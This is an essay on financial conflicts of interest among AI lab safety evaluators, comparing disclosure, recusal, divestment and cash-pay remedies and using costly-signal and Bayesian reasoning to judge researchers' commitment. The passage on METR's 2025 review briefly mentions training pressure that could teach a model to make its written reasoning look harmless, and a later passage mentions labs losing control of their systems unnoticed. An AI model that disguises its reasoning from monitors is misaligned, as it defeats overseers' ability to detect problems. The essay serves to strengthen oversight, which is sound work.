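METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disclose limits on METR's independence, including a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic's right to review the text before publication. But neither has a section on the reviewers' financial interests. If METR followed its policy on conflicts of interest, there was probably nothing left to disclose, but readers can't tell whether that is why the section is missing or whether it was overlooked. A sentence stating that no reviewer held shares in Anthropic or its competitors would remove the doubt.

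Papers by lab staff list each author's employer, so readers can guess that an author owns shares, but not whether the shares are worth $50,000 or $50 million, or whether she has sold them. Disclosure has been poor in other sciences too. Cain cites a survey from around 2001 which found that scientific articles disclosed fewer than 1% of conflicts of interest.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a more detailed procedure. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could matter, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends and former employers, among others. The legal team then chooses a remedy based on how serious the conflict is and whether another reviewer is available. It may tell the people who approve the grant about the conflict, add an independent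 reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Failing to disclose a conflict can count against an employee's performance.

Coefficient Giving also bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. That prevents them from profiting from confidential information, but it may not end a conflict of interest, because an employee who already owned such shares when she joined might need an exception to sell them.

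This procedure has an advantage over a public statement because the legal team can act on what it learns. If it hears about a conflict involving a grantmaker's spouse, it can assign the grant to someone else, whereas a reader could only trust the grantmaker less.

### Holden Karnofsky's disclosures

Under an earlier version of the policy, published by Open Philanthropy, an employee would have a conflict if, for example, their spouse was an executive at one of its grantees. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, has a conflict of this general kind because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. She previously worked at OpenAI and has held equity in both companies.

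Karnofsky has disclosed this conflict many times. When he took leave in 2023 to work on safety standards for AI companies, a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017, under his leadership, to generally stop publishing relationship disclosures, and asked how he would handle conflicts in future. The reader worried that companies might design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so avoid laws, and that a conflict could affect such work through self-deception. Karnofsky replied that 80% of his wife's Anthropic equity was pledged to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and that none of her OpenAI equity was. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he was not sure the other person knew. He added that he might conclude he could not work in this area at all.

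In 2024 he moved to a policy role at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Another reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it, such as turning equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not currently plan to divest fully, and gave three reasons:

- The decision was hers.
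- The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed.
- He could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not she owned shares.

The first reason is fair, though a person whose spouse keeps a stake can still choose which jobs to take. The second is weaker now that Anthropic is publicly listed, because a co-founder can eventually sell or give away nearly all her shares and still have a say in how the founders' controlling votes are cast.

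The third reason is partly right, because selling the shares would not make him indifferent to his wife's work, but the money could still add considerably to his stake in it. If her holding is about average for the co-founders, the fifth that she has not pledged was worth around $4 billion at the offer price. A 30% fall would cost the household about $1.2 billion, and very few people have that much at stake in a spouse's career.

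Disclosure let critics ask precise questions without first having to uncover the marriage. They could find out that the pledge was not binding, that it left out OpenAI and that no sale was planned. But his family's stake stayed the same, and his audience still had to work out how far to discount his views. If he had recommended that labs test their models for dangerous skills every six months, for example, nobody could have known whether he would have recommended every three months without the marriage.

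Karnofsky had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he thought almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity if it had any effect. That is decent evidence that he was not simply protecting her shares. It is weaker evidence that he was impartial about the details of a safety standard, where a modest difference in strictness could matter a great deal to the company and would be hard for outsiders to notice.

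He also took a role with no authority over grants, which limited his power. But in 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his work has included the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. His interest is now obvious to anyone who knows where he works, but he is closer to decisions that affect the share price.

### Legal rules on financial interests

Disclosure alone would not have been enough if Karnofsky had been a federal official. A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive-branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The interests of a spouse or minor child count as the official's own. A breach can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful. An agency can grant a waiver when the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work, and regulations exempt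 minor holdings.

Health research has a milder rule. Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must tell their institution about financial interests above a low threshold. The institution decides whether the interest could affect the research and what to do about it. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) explains that some conflicts must end, but the university can often manage a conflict so that the research continues.

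Auditors of public companies face the strictest rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not consider an accounting firm independent if anyone on the audit team, or in their immediate family, has a direct investment in the client.

The table shows what each rule would mean for a lab's risk evaluator if someone adapted it to cover her own employer's shares.

| Rule | Holding that triggers it | Normal consequence | For a lab's risk evaluator |
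|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Generally more than $15,000 of a listed company's stock, or any stake in a private one | Sell, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver | Sell nearly everything and refuse new shares, or stop judging the company's models |
| Health research rule | Stock and recent payments worth over $5,000 together for a listed company, or any stake in a private one | Report it, after which the institution may manage, reduce or remove the conflict | Declare the shares, and perhaps keep them under a plan such as independent review of her results |
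| Auditor independence | Any direct investment, even one share | The firm cannot act as auditor | Own no shares, and work for someone other than the lab |

At the closing price on 2 December, $15,000 would have bought about 134 Anthropic shares, while the average employee holds around 530,000. Under any of these thresholds, almost every Anthropic employee who owns shares would have a conflict that required some action.

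None of these rules was designed for a company that relies on its own employees to decide whether its product could cause a catastrophe, and taken literally they fit lab employees badly. Section 208 also counts the financial interests of any outside organisation that employs the official, and an auditor may not work for the client. Both rules would exclude a lab's own staff from judging its models, even if they owned no shares. The health research rule, by contrast, exempts an employee's salary and her shares in the institution that employs her, so an Anthropic researcher with a federal health grant would not have to report her Anthropic stock under it.

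Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements do. That comparison supports using more outside evaluators, and the strict rules make sense for them. A METR employee with OpenAI shares could sell them or evaluate a different company, much as an auditor would.

The US government also makes divestment cheaper for its officials. An official who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can get a certificate that postpones tax on the gain if the proceeds go into Treasury securities or diversified funds. A lab researcher who sells for the same reason gets no such relief. Congress could extend it to risk evaluators, though voters might resent a tax break for people with millions of dollars in AI stock.

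### Recusal inside a lab

A lab can decide who evaluates its models and what those people may own, though it cannot change federal tax law. The available measures differ in which of the three kinds of bias they block: deliberate shading of findings, unnoticed bias and a slanted choice of questions.

Recusal blocks all three for the person who steps aside, as long as she really has no influence on the work. It suits an evaluator whose conflict affects only some of her tasks. For example, someone who joins Anthropic with OpenAI shares could stay out of any comparison between the two companies' models.

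Recusal does not suit the ordinary case, in which every evaluator owns shares in the company whose models they judge. If they all stepped aside, nobody would be left to do the evaluation. If only those with the largest holdings did, the evaluation would lose many of the lab's longest-serving people, and their replacements would also own shares. A lab could at least keep executives with very large stakes out of the evaluation and show them only the finished result, though they would still decide whether to release the model.

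Recusal is easier at an independent organisation, but the work can't always be divided by company. For its four-company assessment in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report that drew on all of them. An employee with shares in one company could stay off that company's private report, but she would also have to stay off the public one to avoid the conflict entirely.

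### Selling the shares

An evaluator at a private lab could sell all her vested shares at the first tender offer, and one at a listed lab could sell as soon as the lock-up ended. The shares she sells no longer give her a financial reason to soften a finding, interpret it generously or avoid an awkward test.

A researcher who sells her vested shares still has her unvested ones. In the earlier illustration, the researcher's four-year grant is worth $11.3 million after a fivefold rise. If she sells every vested share after two years, she still has $5.65 million to come. A 30% fall would cost her about $1.7 million, or six years of cash salary, and each new grant would give her more unvested shares.

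Insider-trading law may also leave the researchers whose conflicts matter most with the fewest chances to sell their shares. An evaluator who has just found a serious flaw in an unreleased model may know something important that investors do not, and it could be illegal for her to sell until the public knows. The same restriction could apply in a tender offer, because the law also covers private shares.

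At a listed company, a trading plan made in advance can help. The evaluator adopts it when she has no inside information, sets the dates and amounts of her sales, and waits at least 30 days before the first one. The sales can then go ahead whatever she learns in the meantime. Someone who constantly tests unreleased models may rarely be without inside information, so a lab could ask evaluators to adopt a plan before they start the job.

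Fixed sale dates also give evaluators a reason to delay reporting a bad result until after they sell. Small monthly sales would weaken that incentive, because little money would depend on any one date.

### Paying cash in place of shares

Scholl's proposal to pay evaluators in cash avoids most of these difficulties, because the evaluator never acquires the stake. It removes the effect of the share price on all three routes, but not any bias that comes from working for the company and wanting her team to succeed. The experiments on role and judgement suggest that this bias may be considerable.

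Cash that replaces a researcher's shares should also not depend on her staying at the lab. Suppose a lab converts the researcher's $5.65 million in unvested shares into the same amount of cash, paid monthly over the remaining two years. She would no longer lose money if the share price fell, but she would still lose the unpaid part if the lab dismissed her. To remove that pressure, the lab would have to pay the money at once or promise to pay it even if she left. Labs would probably resist, because they use vesting partly to keep people.

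The lab could offer cash as an alternative to shares and publish who had accepted it. An evaluator who expected the share price to soar might still choose shares, but people who relied on her judgement would know that she could have taken cash.

### A reviewer who works for the trust

More ambitiously, a critic of Anthropic's governance has suggested that the company designate a member of its alignment science team to report regularly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Ideally the trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic could not fire them, and they would hold no equity. Their identity would be public. The critic thought Anthropic was the best governed of the companies trying to build AI as capable as people, but considered that a low bar.

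Of the measures discussed here, having reviewers employed by an outside body with no shares in the company comes closest to the independence that auditors need. The reviewers hold no shares themselves, and the company cannot dismiss them. Selling their shares or being paid in cash would still leave them working for the company, and people may lean towards whoever employs them.

Whether review prevents a slanted choice of questions depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. An Anthropic employee who defended the trust said it already receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company goes ahead with a release. A reviewer who only read those reports would see the results of tests chosen by people with shares. She would need to run her own tests and question staff directly.

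METR's 2025 review shows why follow-up questions matter. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the written reasoning of its model Opus 4, because such pressure could teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. To check for misrepresentation, METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview when it published its review. A reviewer who worked inside the company all year could do many more interviews.

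If Anthropic funded the trust's salaries year by year, it could punish an unwelcome reviewer by cutting the budget, so a fund set up in advance would be safer. The reviewer would also need a guaranteed right to see unreleased models and internal documents, because the trust could hardly tell what it was not being shown.

Research on criticism from outsiders suggests that colleagues might become guarded around a reviewer who reported to the trust. She might also go easy on managers who could later rehire her, so the trust would need to pay her enough to accept a waiting period before she could return to Anthropic's staff.

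The critic mainly doubted the trust itself. It had strong powers on paper, but the critic saw little public sign that it used them and thought it lacked full-time trustees and expertise in AI safety. The Anthropic employee replied that the trust's formal control of board appointments was real and that it was meant to be a backstop rather than a day-to-day manager. They may both be right. A reviewer with no equity could warn the trustees honestly, but the trustees would still have to be willing to act against the wishes of founders and employees, who have billions of dollars at stake and can together overrule them.

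There is no public sign that Anthropic has created such a post. Trying it would be cheap, since five reviewers paid $850,000 each would cost $4.25 million a year, about half an hour of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

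## What pay, and pay given up, show about commitments

Anyone choosing a reviewer for such a post would want to know how much each candidate cares about safety. Candidates can easily say they care, so their decisions about money look like better evidence. An observer can usually learn much more from a researcher giving up shares than from one accepting a well-paid lab job. People tend to admire the first researcher and think less of the second, and there is some logic behind both reactions.

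### When an act tells people apart

The economist Michael Spence studied how people can credibly reveal something about themselves that others can't observe. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) credits the three with laying the foundations of the theory of markets in which one side knows more than the other. Spence looked back on his work in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2002).

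His best-known example is education. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful, but able students find it easier to get than others do. Employers can still sensibly pay graduates more, provided the degree is hard enough that less able students don't think the higher wage is worth the effort.

An act that works in this way is a costly signal. To apply the idea to safety researchers, let *B* be what a person gains when others believe she is committed to safety, such as trust, influence or job offers. Let *c* be the net cost of the act to a committed person and *u* its net cost to an uncommitted one. The act separates the two kinds of people if

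*c* < *B* < *u*

In words, a good reputation must be worth more than the act costs a committed person, but less than it costs an uncommitted one.

Suppose two researchers would each lose $1 million in unvested shares by resigning in protest. The committed one thinks her work is making the world more dangerous, and leaving is worth $700,000 to her, so her net cost is $300,000. The other has no such worry and would lose the full $1 million. If the reputation gained by resigning is worth $500,000 to either of them, only the committed researcher resigns. If it is worth $1.2 million, perhaps because the press makes heroes of people who resign, both resign, and resigning doesn't show which of them is committed.

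The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to commitment by itself. A sacrifice may also stop being informative once people know that others use it as a test. If a trust hired only reviewers who had refused lab shares, ambitious people with no interest in safety would refuse shares to get the job.

### How far one decision should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much to learn from such a decision. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher is strongly committed to safety. Suppose also that 60% of committed people and 80% of uncommitted people would accept a well-paid lab job. All these percentages are invented. If the researcher accepts, the chance that she is committed becomes

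(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

If 60 of 100 committed people and 80 of 100 uncommitted people would accept a lab's offer, then 60 of the 140 who accept are committed. An observer who sees someone accept should lower her estimate that the person is committed only slightly, from 50% to about 43%.

Suppose that half of a group of 200 people are committed, and that 10% of the committed people and 2% of the uncommitted people would give up a large grant of shares over safety. Ten of the 12 people who give up the grant would be committed, so giving it up raises the probability that someone is committed from 50% to 83%. Keeping the grant is very weak evidence that someone is uncommitted, because 90% of committed people would keep it too.

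The table shows how the results depend on the assumptions, including the observer's starting opinion.

| What the researcher does | Committed people who would | Uncommitted people who would | Result from 20% | Result from 50% | Result from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a lab job | 60% | 80% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| Accepts a lab job that offers unusual influence over safety | 80% | 60% | 25% | 57% | 84% |
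| Keeps a large grant | 90% | 98% | 19% | 48% | 79% |
| Gives up a large grant | 10% | 2% | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| Gives up a large grant when leaving brings fame | 10% | 8% | 24% | 56% | 83% |
| Gives up a large grant when most committed people would rather donate it | 3% | 2% | 27% | 60% | 86% |

How far a choice should shift the estimate of someone's commitment depends only on the ratio between the two groups' percentages. Taking a lab job could be evidence for or against commitment, since a committed researcher may want the job to influence the most capable models. For giving up a grant, the result depends heavily on the 2% figure for uncommitted people, which nobody has measured. If 1% of them would do it, the probability of commitment rises from 83% to 91%, and if 5% would, it falls to 67%.

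### Jacob Coxon

Axios reported that Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested. The size of his grant is not public. If it matched the grant in the earlier illustration, it was worth $2.27 million over four years, and about $284,000 (an eighth) would have vested after six months.

The shares would have grown in value by then. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, soon after he joined, and the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97. On those figures, the first eighth of the grant would have been worth roughly $500,000 at the close.

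Coxon could have stayed two more months, collected those shares and then issued the same warning. Someone who wanted both money and attention had an obvious reason to wait, so his timing is fairly good evidence that something else mattered more to him. He may have wanted to speak before the listing, or thought the matter too urgent to leave until November, and either reason fits a commitment to safety.

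Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of commitment than the phrase "gave up his equity" suggests. He had not yet earned any Anthropic shares, and would have had to work another three years and eight months to get the whole grant. He also had equity from OpenAI. Huamani reported that Coxon said he had spent three years at the two companies combined, so he was probably at OpenAI long enough to receive a good deal of stock. If that made him rich, $500,000 may not have mattered much to him.

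He could also still profit from his warning if talk of all-powerful AI raises the value of every lab. But he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, so he was harsher about OpenAI, whose shares he still held. He also said he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. Because that admission weakened his story, it is good evidence of his honesty, independent of his pay.

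### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, so he was no longer an employee when he backed Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hoped to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.

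The essay does not mention equity. Outsiders don't know how much of his stock had yet to vest, so they can't tell whether the move cost him a few hundred thousand dollars or many millions. If he still owns Anthropic shares, METR may also have to keep him off its work on Anthropic, the company he knows best.

Engels moved to METR from Google DeepMind. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile that still gives his old job, describes him as a research scientist working on stress-testing alignment and previously a PhD student. There is no public information about his stock. He could have sold any vested Alphabet shares before he left, so he probably gave up only unvested shares and future grants. If he had finished his doctorate only recently, he may not have built up a large holding.

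Both men gave up the prospect of more equity, which is some evidence of commitment. But people also take pay cuts for work they enjoy, and METR's work may have appealed to them more.

### What scientists give up to publish

Some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several job offers. Firms that let their staff publish paid 25% less on average. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs.

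Stern had to compare offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a star biologist is offered $100,000 without the right to publish and $75,000 with it, while a weaker one is offered $60,000 and $45,000. Each would give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But if the star takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker biologist takes the job that doesn't, a salary survey would show the scientist who publishes earning $15,000 more.

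Stern suggested that a firm might work this way because its researchers have a "taste" for science, or because taking part in science is its "ticket of admission" to new discoveries. The second reason could make researchers more valuable to the firm and raise their pay. If so, the 25% discount may understate how much they like publishing.

A biologist who accepts $75,000 instead of $100,000 for work she enjoys more hasn't shown that she would make a sacrifice to protect other people. A safety researcher who takes a pay cut to move to METR may likewise want the freedom to criticise companies, or prefer the colleagues. Her pay cut reflects how much she values everything she prefers about the job together, including its effect on the world.

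The gap between METR's pay and a lab's is far larger than 25%, but the difference shouldn't be credited to commitment, because someone earning $850,000 can lose half of it and still live very well, which is not true of most young biologists. A better test of commitment is whether a researcher will do useful work that is dull. If she turns down an interesting project to spend six months checking logs for signs that a model cheated, she probably isn't doing it because she enjoys the work.

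### Why a sacrifice may cost less than it seems

The same financial loss matters less to a richer researcher. Giving up $500,000 takes half the savings of someone with $1 million, but only 5% of the savings of someone with $10 million. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers is unusually strong evidence of commitment because the equity at risk was most of what his family owned. Outsiders don't know what share of their wealth was at stake for Coxon, Benton or Engels. A nonprofit that keeps pay low to attract committed people will also attract people who don't need the money.

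Some people leave shares behind because they expect the price to fall. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and publicly advised his former colleagues to sell what they could. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, reports that Ho thought the frontier labs were overvalued and that a 50% fall after a listing was more plausible than a doubling. Ho had about $700,000 of stock that he could not sell until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had ended.

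Ho did not present his departure as a protest about safety, but a researcher who shared his view of the price and did resign over safety would, by her own estimate, give up much less than the headlines implied. Others are more hopeful about the price. Dina reported that on the day Anthropic listed, the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share, compared with the offer price of $83. A grant worth $1 million at the offer price would be worth $1.8 million at Needham's target and $500,000 if the shares fell 50% below the offer price.

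Fear of AI can make shares less valuable to a person. Someone who thinks humanity will probably not survive until her grant vests has little use for the money. Forfeiting the grant is strong evidence that she believes the danger is real, but weaker evidence that she is generous.

Fame weakens a resignation as evidence of commitment only if the person expected it. Most people who resign attract little notice, and Coxon could hardly have counted on getting more than 115 million views. The next researcher to resign will have seen his audience and have more reason to hope for a large one, so an identical resignation would now be slightly weaker evidence.

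Commitment can also lead a researcher to stay at a lab, if she plans to donate her shares. Carlsmith gave possible donations as one reason for accepting his equity. If most committed people reason this way, few of them will give up shares, as in the last row of the table, and an observer who uses forfeiture to identify committed people will miss many of them.

### Warnings from people who still work at the labs

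Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction while they worked for Anthropic, two months before the company sold shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Marks also said more senior employees are generally more concerned. If Hubinger and Marks own shares, as most of the staff do, their warnings went against their apparent financial interest, which may have made colleagues more willing to listen.

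Sceptics see such warnings as advertising and have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", as Bloomberg noted in June. Critics also think Anthropic and OpenAI want to invite regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead, according to Axios.

Anthropic's share offering gave some indication of whether talk of extinction attracts investors. After Hubinger's post, The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that the prospectus would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Mowshowitz later found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the company would list public hostility to AI as a key risk to the business.

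A company that thought fear helped sell shares would probably have emphasised the warnings more. But lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, and the warnings might still impress customers or lawmakers. The shares did well on their first day, so the warnings did not scare investors away.

The content of a warning also matters. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about the superintelligence they might help to build. A customer can accept both claims and keep using Claude, so making them was less risky for him than saying that a model already on sale was unsafe. But he also said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

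Speaking out may be less risky for top researchers than for other staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after scientists have enormous leverage over their employers, favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post their opinions. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

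OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have increased the amount that researchers inside labs expect to lose by speaking out. A researcher with $5 million in unvested shares who thinks speaking out carries a 1% chance of dismissal faces an expected loss of $50,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $250,000. A warning from inside a lab is therefore probably better evidence of commitment now than it was in September.

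### Sincere people can be wrong

Coxon and Ho both criticised the industry while they held OpenAI stock, and both seem to mean what they say, but they disagree about the most important question. Coxon thinks the labs are racing towards AI that improves itself and could kill everyone. Ho told Roytburg that he doesn't expect models to improve themselves, because they are bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results matter. At least one of them is wrong, and we can't tell which from the money each stood to lose. Ho also now has a financial interest in the answer, because his company will sell data for training models in the judgement he says they lack.

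A sacrifice helps to rule out lying, but not honest error. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a particular danger at 10%, and a sincere researcher would come to believe in the danger 70% of the time if it were real and 35% of the time if it were not. Her warning should raise the observer's estimate to about 18%. If she also gives up a fortune, the observer can be more confident that she is sincere, but the estimate stays at about 18% unless the sacrifice shows that she had better evidence or thought harder about the danger.

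Several warnings from one company are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people who work together may share the same mistake. Benton, for example, mentions that Hubinger was his manager at Anthropic. Agreement between a lab researcher and an outsider who had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier would be more persuasive.

### Evidence other than pay

What people did before safety work paid well can be evidence of their commitment. Benton points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone was making money from language models. Few people would have chosen the field for the salary then, but some could have chosen it because they liked hard puzzles. Someone who was committed in 2017 may also no longer be after ten years and a large shareholding. The date of entry shows almost nothing about the commitment of someone who joined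 the field in 2026, when the labs were already paying safety researchers very well.

Conditions for leaving are useful if a researcher writes them down before she is tempted to ignore them. "I will leave if things get bad" commits her to little, because she can always decide that things are not yet bad enough. "I will resign if the company releases a model without the safeguards it promised" describes an event that other people can check. If she stays after that happens, her colleagues can point to the condition and ask her why, though she may have a good answer.

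Alex Turner quit Google DeepMind in 2026. In a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he noted that on 1 January he had recorded a forecast of whether he would leave that year. The forecast helps readers judge his reasons, though it was not a promise. If he already thought he would probably leave, later events explain less of his decision.

Turner's conduct before he left is better evidence. He campaigned inside the company against a deal with the Pentagon, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* says he sent a proposal to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed. By Turner's account, the contract had no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying by AI, and he resigned because he could not stay in good conscience. The dispute was about how people would use AI, so it is weaker evidence of how he would handle a dangerous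 test result. But he had argued with his managers, at some risk to his career, before he could gain any public credit for it.

The closest test of a risk evaluator's commitment is how she behaved when a finding threatened a launch. She may have insisted on repeating a test that others wanted to drop, or signed a report that her manager disliked. She can lose goodwill or a promotion by doing this, and these acts are closer to the job than resigning is. They also happen repeatedly. If each of three independent acts is twice as likely from a committed person as from an uncommitted one, together they raise a 50% estimate that she is committed to 89%, compared with 83% for giving up a large grant.

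Outsiders rarely hear about this conduct, and colleagues who remember it may be bound by confidentiality or want to protect a friend. An organisation hiring a reviewer could ask her about a time when she delayed something her employer wanted, and then ask the person she delayed about it. It could also ask about a time when she investigated a worry and concluded that the model was safe, since a reviewer who always finds danger is not much use either.
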